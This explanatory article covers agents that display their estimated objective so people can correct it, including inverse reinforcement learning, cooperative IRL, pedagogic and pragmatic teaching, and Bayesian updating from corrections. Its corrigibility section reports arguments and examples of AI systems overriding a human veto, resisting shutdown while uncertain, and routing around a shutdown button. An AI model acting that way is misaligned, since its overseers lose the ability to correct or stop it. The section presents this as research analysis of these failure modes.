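# Agents that explain their current objective so humans can correct it

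## How the exchange works and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions. It needs an objective to choose usefully, but even experts often find it difficult or impossible to list what they want completely, accurately and in a form that a planning program can use, as Sanneman points out in *Transparent Value Alignment* (2024). Many agents therefore estimate the objective from what a person does, and the estimate can be wrong. Some agents use a two-way exchange, a repeated cycle in which they show the person their estimate, take a correction, revise the estimate and show it again.

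When an agent infers an objective without stating it, the person has to guess what it inferred. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The teacher guides the arm several times, concentrating on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. When the robot later works alone, it holds the cup level but goes uncomfortably close to the laptop. The demonstrations fit two explanations equally well. Either the teacher doesn't care about the laptop, or the teacher cares but had no attention to spare for it. More demonstrations of the same kind would not show which is right.

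The teacher sees a robot too near a laptop and has to work out why. Merker and colleagues had twelve people teach a real arm a version of this task. In one condition, the robot first carried the cup the way its current estimate favoured; in another, it named in a sentence the feature it was unsure about. People who only watched the robot often misidentified the feature that needed work, while those who got the sentence overwhelmingly reported working on the feature it named. The sentence was always correct in the study, which a robot outside the laboratory could not guarantee. It is less clear whether the sentence improved what the robot learned. It led to a better result only when the learning algorithm gave the named feature extra weight in the new demonstrations, and the differences between conditions lost statistical significance once the analysis used that weighting in every condition.

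### Rewards, features and beliefs

What the person wants enters the mathematics as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a score. The score depends on *features*, which are measured aspects of behaviour such as distance from the laptop or tilt of the cup, and on *weights*, which say how much each feature counts. In robotics the thing that gets a score is usually a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of states the robot passes through from start to finish. The commonest reward function is a weighted sum:

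R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ)

Here τ is the trajectory, φ₁(τ) is the total of the first feature along it, and θ₁ is the weight on that feature. The agent can measure the features, but only the person has any knowledge of the weights, and few people could state theirs as numbers.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. IRL assumes that the person acted well or nearly well by their own standard, and looks for a reward function that would explain what they did. Usually, many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which Ng and Russell (2000) treat as a central difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among the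 candidates, they use a rule of thumb that picks the function under which the observed behaviour most clearly outperforms the alternatives.

Another remedy is to keep several candidates and put a probability on each. Together, the candidates and their probabilities are a *belief*. An agent's *estimate* may be a belief or a single best guess. A best guess gives a person who sees it something definite to object to, but it hides how unsure the agent is.

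### Once round the exchange

The agent first estimates its objective from demonstrations, earlier corrections, or only the assumptions its designers gave it. It then produces a *display* of that estimate, which may be a list of weights, example behaviour, a question or a sentence. The person responds with a *correction*, meaning any input that signals the estimate is wrong, such as a rejection, a choice between options, a push on the robot's arm, a fresh demonstration or an edit to the text. The agent updates its estimate, acts on it and displays again so that the person can check how it interpreted the correction. This check matters because corrections are easy to misread. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down towards the table may tilt the cup by accident, and unless the robot shows what it inferred from the push, no one will notice that it also inferred something about tilt.

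Yuan, Gao and colleagues (*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, 2022) ran the full cycle in a game with a human commander and a team of robot scouts. The researchers tracked three quantities: the person's real priorities, the robots' estimate of those priorities, and what the person thinks that estimate is. Corrections should bring the robots' estimate closer to the real priorities, and displays should give the person a more accurate idea of the estimate. People correct the estimate they think the agent has, so someone who misreads a display may well change a weight that was already right.

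The main argument for expecting displays to speed up teaching is that people may not be able to keep track of everything the agent believes. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that an ideal teacher would follow the agent's belief throughout the interaction and choose each action to fill the largest gap in it. If the agent shows where its understanding is weak, people should be able to teach more efficiently. In 2021 this was a prediction for a planned experiment, and whether it holds depends a good deal on what the display looks like.

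### Learning without showing, and showing without learning

In one-way learning, such as standard inverse reinforcement learning, the person gives the agent information but the agent does not deliberately send any back. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the limits of this approach with a person making coffee while a robot watches. Making a cup efficiently teaches the robot little. The person would teach it more by showing it where the spare coffee is and explaining what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. It would be better still if the robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does. A method that treats the person as an expert acting alone doesn't allow for this teaching or questioning, so the paper instead proposes a two-player game in which both sides have reason to communicate.

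*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reports how people experienced a one-way learner. Ten participants corrected a robot arm by pushing it while it carried a cup. One version of the robot treated pushes as evidence about the reward function and replanned the rest of its motion. The other gave way to the push and then returned to its original path. The learning robot needed less force and less time, and on a seven-point scale participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, against 1.70 for the other. But they did not find it more predictable. They rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response to a correction at 4.70 for the learner and 4.90 for the other, a difference well within chance. One participant remarked that after a hard enough push the arm "would seem to fall into another mode". With only ten participants, all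 from technical backgrounds, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in predictability.

The participants could see the arm move, so the robot did convey some information. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, call this implicit communication, a side effect of a person watching a robot learn. Explicit communication is a signal designed to convey what the robot has learned, such as regions highlighted on a screen. The difference between one-way learning and a two-way exchange is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on whether the person can read enough of the robot's estimate to aim a correction at it.

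One-way explanation has the opposite gap, because the person comes to understand the agent better but the agent doesn't change. Yuan and colleagues describe most explainable AI as a "static machine" facing a "dynamic human", where a user's input may change which explanation appears next but rarely changes how the system makes its decisions. The teaching system in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) does have a feedback loop. It demonstrates behaviour that reveals the agent's reward function, tests whether the person can predict what the agent would do, gives immediate feedback on wrong answers and then sets a remedial test. But the loop corrects only the person, so the system would still teach the reward function if it were wrong.

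### Where the idea came from

The usual starting point is a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), who wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people who use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both quote this sentence but omit the middle, where Wiener explains that people cannot interfere because the machine can finish something irreversible while they still "have not the data to intervene". That clause is the closest to the two-way exchange. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because they receive no signals about where their limbs are. Similarly, a person may have every means of changing a machine's course but lack the information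 they need to know that they should.

Two later lines of research each took up half of this. IRL, which researchers usually trace to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), deals with getting the purpose into the machine, while explainable AI deals with getting information out. Correction was an early concern in explainable AI. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), a progress update from the US defence research agency DARPA, lists six questions that users have about AI systems, the last of which is "How do I correct an error?" In 2022, Teso, Stammer and colleagues surveyed work on that question in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, which covers systems whose users read an explanation and then edit or debug the model behind it.

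The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) defines value alignment, the effort to make machines pursue what people want, as iterative and two-way. But Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) report in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* that the dominant approach still treats the agent as a passive recipient of guidance. They also warn that an agent whose behaviour can repair a person's trust can use the same means to manipulate that person. The two-way exchange is vulnerable to this because it treats the person's objective as the fixed standard for the agent's estimate, and the agent's display could be persuasive enough to change that objective.

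### A cup, a laptop and two routes

A cut-down version of the cup task is small enough to work by hand. A robot has to carry a cup past a laptop, and each route it could take has two scores between 0 and 1. Closeness is high when the route passes near the laptop, and time is high when the route is slow. The person would like less of both, so the reward function has a minus sign:

reward = −(w × closeness + (1 − w) × time)

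The weight on closeness is w, and the weight on time is 1 − w. The weights can be made to add up to 1 because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of routes. The robot assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three values of w: 0.2 for a person who mostly wants the cup quickly, 0.5 for one who cares equally about both, and 0.8 for one who mostly wants the laptop safe.

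Route A passes close to the laptop and has values of 0.9 for closeness and 0.1 for time. Route B stays farther away and has values of 0.1 for closeness and 0.8 for time. If w, the weight on closeness, is 0.2, the reward for route A is −(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = −0.26. The other rewards are calculated the same way.

| Weight on closeness (w) | Reward of route A | Reward of route B | Better route |
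|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.26 | −0.66 | A |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.45 | B, narrowly |
| 0.8 | −0.74 | −0.24 | B |
| Average over the robot's belief | −0.50 | −0.45 | B, narrowly |

A silent robot takes route B. If the person's true w is 0.2, they get 0.40 less reward than route A would have given, and they cannot tell whether the robot is convinced that the laptop matters or has no idea and chose B because its average reward was 0.05 higher. If the true w is 0.8, the person sees nothing wrong, and the robot seems to understand them. The error is still there, and it can show up when a new route opens, such as a route C with 0.4 for closeness and 0.3 for time. Route C's average reward over the robot's belief is −0.35, the best of the three, so the robot switches to it. The person with w = 0.8 now gets −0.38, where route B would have given −0.24.

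When A and B are the only routes, the robot could show its estimate of w in several ways. It could list the three values of w with their probabilities. It could report just the average, 0.5, though a robot certain that w is 0.5 would report the same number. It could trace route B in the air before setting off, or ask the person to choose between A and B. Or it could say, "I plan to go around the laptop, but I don't know how much that matters to you compared with speed."

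A person in a hurry could then reject route B, choose route A, push the arm towards the shorter path, or type 0.2 over the robot's numbers. These corrections carry different amounts of information. Typing 0.2 gives the robot an exact value, whereas a choice only makes some values more likely than others. For example, people with w = 0.5 and w = 0.8 would both choose B. How much a choice should change the three probabilities depends on how reliably the person chooses.

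Some objections don't correspond to any value of w. For example, the person might refuse route B because the cup tips on the wide turn and the coffee will spill, but tilt is not among this robot's features. If the robot can change only w, it will change w and wrongly revise its estimate of how much laptops matter to the person.

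## Why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning leads both sides to communicate

In the cup task, a person can pick a route because it is the best one for them or to give the robot information it needs. These two reasons sometimes favour different routes. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) is a mathematical game for working out when the person should pick the more informative route. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Both get more reward when the robot is better informed, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being instructed to.

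### The elements of the game

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the cup task |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | where the arm, cup and laptop are |
| Aᴴ | the actions open to the person | choosing a route, pushing the arm |
| Aᴿ | the actions open to the robot | moving, tracing a route in the air |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | how far the arm gives way to a push |
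| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ, which only the person sees | the three values of w |
| R | the reward function, which depends on θ and pays both players the same | minus the weighted sum of closeness and time |
| P₀ | the starting probabilities of states and of θ, which both players know | 1/3 for each value of w |
| γ | a discount factor from 0 to 1, which makes later rewards count for less | 1, if lateness matters only through the time feature |

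A random draw from P₀ sets the starting state and θ. At each step both players see the state, choose an action, receive the reward and see what the other did. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Both players' policies can use everything that has happened so far, but only the person's can also use θ. An optimal pair of policies has the highest expected total reward.

A robot that shares a person's reward function is rewarded when the person gets what they want, not when the robot gets the same thing for itself. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to get coffee for that person.

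An optimal pair is the best the person and the robot could do if they agreed on a complete plan before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding it does not solve the practical problem, because a real robot meets people who have not agreed on a plan with it in advance.

### One planner in place of two players

Games in which several players hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general. In CIRL only θ is private, so the game can be restated as a problem for a single planner, a hypothetical coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "push the arm down if w is 0.2, otherwise leave it alone". The person looks up their own w and follows the rule. Because the coordinator makes every decision without seeing θ, its problem is a *partially observable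 Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of one agent planning when it cannot observe everything that matters. Existing POMDP algorithms can solve it.

The reduction also shows that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state, the robot's belief about θ and, for the person, θ itself. The robot can discard the history once it has updated its belief, but the person needs to know that belief to act well.

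The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. With four actions for the person and three values of w, there are 4³ = 64 rules, and with ten values there are more than a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows how to discard nearly all of them. At each point in the planning, the algorithm already has the robot's intended response to every action the person might take, so it can calculate the person's best action for each θ and search over only the robot's actions. This made exact solvers several orders of magnitude faster. The method also works for people who make mistakes, as long as the chance of each action depends on how good that action is.

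### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot is learning from a person, it can be a mistake for the person to act like an expert working alone, as standard IRL assumes. In the game they use for the proof, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

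Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects expert behaviour would learn from this only that θ is below 0.5, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the items they make but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

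By the same arithmetic, one of each is the best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. People therefore have a reason to act differently from an expert when the robot assumes they are acting like one.

The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in this one teaching helps very little. Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earns about 69.3 with teaching and 69.0 without it.

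A simulation in the same paper tested a richer task. During the first half, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid while the robot watched. In the second half the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward on each square depended on either 3 or 10 features, each measuring nearness to a fixed point, and the robot inferred their weights by IRL. The expert demonstrator simply collected as much reward as it could. The teaching demonstrator approximated the best response to a robot running IRL, by choosing the path with the highest score on this formula:

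score = reward along the path − η × (distance between the path's features and the target features)²

The target is the feature totals that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true weights. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to get closer to that target. In one example with two areas of high reward, the teacher visited both. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that area was.

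The researchers ran both demonstrators on the same 500 randomly chosen sets of weights. They measured *regret*, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. They also measured the difference between the estimated and true rewards, and between the behaviours each would produce. The teacher did better on all three measures, with F above 962 and p below 0.0001 each time. An F statistic that large means the advantage was very consistent, but it doesn't measure how much reward the robot gained from the teaching. The teacher was also a program that knew exactly how the robot would interpret its path, which no human teacher does.

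A follow-up varied how reliable the robot expected its teacher to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path.

### A robot that expects to be taught

If people have a reason to teach, the robot can take that into account when it interprets them. A *pedagogic* teacher chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a *pragmatic* learner assumes that its teacher does this, so it also draws conclusions from what the teacher did not do. A *literal* teacher acts as the task alone requires, and a literal robot assumes that every teacher is literal. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solved the CIRL game for a pedagogic person and a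 pragmatic robot. They did not assume a perfect teacher. The probability that the person picks an action is proportional to

exp(β × Q)

where Q is the total reward the pair can expect after that action, given θ and the robot's current belief. The *rationality parameter* β is high for someone who reliably picks the best action and near zero for someone who picks at random. After seeing an action, the robot works out how probable it would have been under each θ and shifts its belief towards the values that made it likely. This is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action and the interpretation depends on Q. The algorithm looks for a solution in which the two agree, starting from the end of the task and working backwards.

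Their test was a simulated kitchen in which the person wants a particular dish and cannot say which. In one run the person wants soup, but the robot begins by believing that it is salad. On the second turn the person waits. Someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so the pragmatic robot concludes that the dish is soup and helps to finish it. A literal robot sees exactly the same actions and fails. With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right dish this often:

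| How reliable the person is | Literal person and robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, the simulated person behaves just as the robot expects. Real people might not, even if they are trying to help. Fisac and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a red button and a blue button to tell a robot whether to fetch a red or a blue object. The person can press either button to request the red object, as long as the robot expects that choice. The mathematics allows both conventions, so the person and the robot need some other way to settle on the same one.

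### Mistaking one kind of teacher for another

A robot rarely knows whether a person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difficulty with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. When an undecided robot sees someone take the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden, while a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, becomes certain. If grass is actually allowed and a literal person just happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot is certain of something false.

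They prove a ranking that holds in any game where both sides share a payoff:

1. pedagogic person, pragmatic robot (best)
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pragmatic robot (worst)

The proof has three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. A pedagogic person by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

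Of the two mistakes, treating a literal person as a teacher leaves the pair worse off. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot may be the safer choice, but that doesn't follow from the ranking alone, which orders the four payoffs without showing how far apart they are. If the payoffs were 10, 2, 1 and 0, a literal robot would lose 8 with a pedagogic person, while a pragmatic robot would lose only 1 with a literal person. If half of all people were pedagogic, the pragmatic robot would average 5 and the literal robot 1.5.

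Evidence from people further weakens the case for the pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan reanalysed an earlier experiment in which sixty people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours could be safe or lose them 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people were asked only to score well. In the other, they also earned a bonus based on the points scored by a learner who would see their path. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, although theory favours the pragmatic robot in that case. This difference could have been due to chance, but the pragmatic robot had clearly won in simulations with ideal teachers.

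Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach does so. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70.0% of them. When the researchers simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also depart from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people's actions better did not help. The robot needs to tell reward functions apart, and a model can get worse at this even as it gets better at predicting actions.

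Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds. They show that a literal robot can leave people with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Someone working alone on the wide shape has to place a block at the side. Someone working on the tall shape could do either. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is b, a block at the side raises it to

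2b / (1 + b)

When b is below 1/3, the result is still below 1/2, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its own block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it, no matter how reliable the robot thinks they are.

The pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted the tall shape would have put the block on top, since that signals the goal clearly and without penalty. It therefore treats a block at the side as a request for the wide shape, whatever it believed before. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning yields an optimal solution in every game where each goal has its own unambiguous signal and signalling carries no penalty.

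The proof assumes a perfectly rational person. If the robot starts strongly convinced of the wrong shape, the signal can depend on very small differences in expected reward, which real people might not notice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are more responsive even when their model of the person is inaccurate. That is true in the example, but responsiveness also causes errors. A literal person who wants the tall shape will put a block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wide one. The grass example contains the same error. The pragmatic robot lets people who know the convention correct it, but someone has to tell them the convention.

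### What the person is supposed to know

All of these solutions need the person to know what the robot currently believes. In the game, the person can calculate this exactly, because both players know the starting probabilities and see every action, and the person knows how the robot updates its belief. Displaying the belief would therefore tell the person nothing new. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that real people cannot observe the robot's belief. They assume that people can infer it from the robot's behaviour, and treat any inaccuracy as noise in people's actions. But a person with a false idea of the robot's belief will keep correcting the wrong thing, which random noise models poorly. Displaying the robot's actual belief could correct that false idea.

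*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) explicitly models the person's guess about what the robot believes. The simulated person keeps 100 candidate versions of the robot's belief. After each robot action, candidates that made the action more likely gain weight, and a resampling step copies the heavier candidates and drops the lighter ones. The person then uses this guess to choose what to teach. In simulated kitchen and grid tasks, the method matched the person's true preferences more closely than three alternatives, one of which also treated the person as fallible but left out the guess about the robot's belief.

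The person's guess about the robot's belief took about 260 steps to settle when β was 1 and about 80 when β was 10, though, and it never settled when β was 0.5. A robot that could state its belief would spare people that wait. Knowing the belief is also not enough to correct it. The person's guess was closer to the robot's belief with β at 10 than at 5, but the robot ended up further from the person's real preference. The researchers think this is because highly rational people take fewer actions that teach the robot. Every person in the study was simulated, and the robot's planner assumed that the person already knew its belief. The study therefore supports modelling the gap between the guess and the belief, but it doesn't show how real people cope with it.

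### Games with more than a handful of goals

Earlier experiments on such games involved fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft house-building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person can see the house plan. Both players gain a point when either one places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

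The researchers solved only the assistant's side of the game. They trained the assistant to respond as well as possible to a fixed model of the person, so the modeled person never plans around what the assistant believes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about an unknown house were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to search ahead. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179.

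The choice of simulated person also mattered. Models that only maximised reward predicted real players poorly, so the researchers settled on one that combined planning with imitation of five people they had recorded.

Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant that had learned to imitate a human helper got 1.7, and an expert human helper got 4.0. Players were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break other wrong ones itself. The assistant and player communicate without a separate display, since the blocks the assistant places show its estimate and the player corrects it by breaking the wrong ones. It probably helps that misplaced blocks are easy to see and remove.

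AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible pair of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a simpler, repeated game in which the preference may change each round. Its algorithms guarantee that average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

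In their solution, the person changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly, so the assistant can keep up. Learning is faster if the two agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant. This somewhat supports settling conventions early. However, the "person" here is an algorithm that solves a difficult optimisation problem, and the assistant finds out how much reward it earned after every round, whereas real people seldom solve such problems or give such regular feedback.

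### Whether the agent keeps accepting corrections

Supporters of CIRL hope it will also make agents safe to correct. Such agents are usually called *corrigible*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition of a corrigible agent as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to cooperate, because someone who tries to stop it probably knows something it doesn't.

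Suppose a robot can take an action worth +1 if it has understood the person and −1 if it has not. The person can veto the action, in which case the result is worth 0, and judges correctly 95% of the time. If the robot is 60% sure it has understood, acting regardless is worth 0.20 on average and respecting the veto is worth 0.55. If it is 99% sure, acting regardless is worth 0.98 and respecting the veto is worth 0.94. Acting regardless is better once the robot is more than 95% sure, because it is then more confident in its estimate than in the person's judgement.

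Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The post gives the example of an AI that has decided to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The AI has some use for people until it learns which colour they prefer.

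Beyond the veto calculation, the critics argue that an agent unsure what people want has an alternative to letting them switch it off. It can keep running, study them, and then pursue what it has learned. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over any remaining doubt and behaves as if its objective were fixed. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still unsure.

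Defenders reply that the confident agent may well be right. If its candidate objectives included the true one and it understands how people's behaviour relates to what they want, it overrules them mostly when they are making a mistake by their own standard. The robot that ignored the veto at 99% did get the person more reward on average. Defenders see the real danger as starting assumptions that exclude the truth, a problem for most approaches to alignment. The critics largely accept this, but they wanted corrigibility to protect against bad starting assumptions, and uncertainty within those assumptions doesn't do that, which seems to me the stronger point.

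Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes the critics' case with a game in which the starting assumptions contain a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50 because θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one case in ten, a mistake in the code flips the sign, and the robot calculates the risky path's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. This robot prefers the risky path whatever θ is, so nothing the person tells it about θ changes its choice. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ = 1, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does.

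Adding a shutdown button changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. A display might reveal the wrong sign before the robot sets off, but the robot would still have no incentive to accept the correction. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can ask for the safe path and shut down any robot that goes the other way. This strategy earns 0.9 on average, but it fails if the robot can find a route where the button doesn't work.

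Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would have earned by carrying on leaves shutdown to chance, since the robot will avoid the button for even a trivial gain. Carey points out that the earlier theorems supporting deference assume the robot has correct beliefs about θ, and recommends systems whose obedience depends on much less, such as a single small piece of verified code.

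Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a more ambitious aim. The agent would let its programmers watch and correct it because it thinks its own formula for learning from people might be wrong, and this doubt would not be "just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". CIRL has no obvious place for this kind of doubt, because the robot can be uncertain only about what its designers included in the game.

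## How a correction changes the agent's estimate, and what mistaken corrections do

When someone in the cup task picks route B over route A, the robot has to work out what that reveals about w, the weight on staying away from the laptop. To do so it needs a model of how people choose. Most methods use the exponential rule from Fisac and colleagues' kitchen game, which researchers call the *Boltzmann model*. For two routes, it gives

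P(B | w) = exp(β × reward of B) / (exp(β × reward of A) + exp(β × reward of B))

Here P(B | w) is the probability that a person with weight w picks route B, and β is the rationality parameter. *Bayes' rule* then turns the choice into a new belief. The robot multiplies its old probability for each value of w by the chance that someone with that value would have picked B, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With β = 5, this gives:

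| w | Probability before | Chance of picking B | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The average value of w rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The probability of w = 0.5 hardly changes, because the two routes are almost equally good for someone with that weight. If β is 1, the robot expects many more mistakes, so the same choice gives probabilities of 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41, and the average rises only to 0.54.

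A value of β is meaningful only when the scale of the rewards is fixed, because doubling β and halving every weight leaves the choice probabilities the same. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, fix the scale by holding the overall size of the weights constant. In the cup task, the two weights always add up to 1, which also fixes the scale.

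### What one mistaken choice does

Suppose the person's true w is 0.8 but they pick route A by accident, perhaps because they misread the display. With β = 5, the robot's probabilities become 0.63, 0.31 and 0.05, and the average falls to 0.33. If the person picks B every time after that, the average is back above 0.5 after two choices, but it takes four for 0.8 to become the most likely value, compared with one if they hadn't made the mistake.

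The mistake is hard to undo because the robot takes it as strong evidence. According to the model, someone with w = 0.5 picks A about 44% of the time and someone with w = 0.8 only about 8% of the time. Picking A therefore shifts the odds towards 0.5 by a factor of almost six, while each later choice of B shifts them back by a factor of only 1.6. The problem gets worse as the robot's trust in the person increases:

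| β the robot assumes | Average w after one correct choice | Average w after one mistaken choice | Correct choices needed after the mistake before w = 0.8 is most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 9 |

A robot that assumes a low β recovers quickly from mistakes but learns less from each correct choice.

These figures also depend on every choice being independent evidence. Someone who misread the display will probably misread it again if the robot repeats the question, and the robot will count the second answer as confirmation of the first. With β = 5, two mistaken choices of A in a row reduce the probability of w = 0.8 to 0.6%.

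### Learning from a push

A person's choice between two routes is easy to model because the robot knows exactly what the alternatives were, but it is less useful when neither route is good. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* that people find it hard to judge between two equally poor trajectories, which they often face early in learning. By pushing the robot, the person can show it something better than its current plan.

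Pushes are harder to interpret, though. The person could have pushed in any direction with any strength, and a push lasts a moment while the reward function scores a whole trajectory. Bajcsy and co-authors published a method in 2017 that copes with this while the robot is still moving, and Losey and colleagues later set out the full derivation. It has four steps:

1. The robot bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end fixed, and treats the result as what the person wanted.
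2. It assumes that people are more likely to ask for a trajectory with a high reward, and less likely to ask for a large change, since pushing takes effort.
3. It updates its weights: new θ = old θ + α × (features of the bent trajectory − features of the planned trajectory).
4. It plans a new trajectory with the new weights and carries on.

The number α sets how far a single push can move the weights. For example, suppose the robot starts with a weight of −0.5 on both closeness and time, and its plan scores 0.6 for closeness and 0.3 for time. A push changes these scores to 0.4 and 0.35. With α = 0.5, the weight on closeness becomes −0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.6, and the weight on time becomes −0.475. The robot now penalizes closeness more and time slightly less, because the person accepted a slower route to keep it farther from the laptop.

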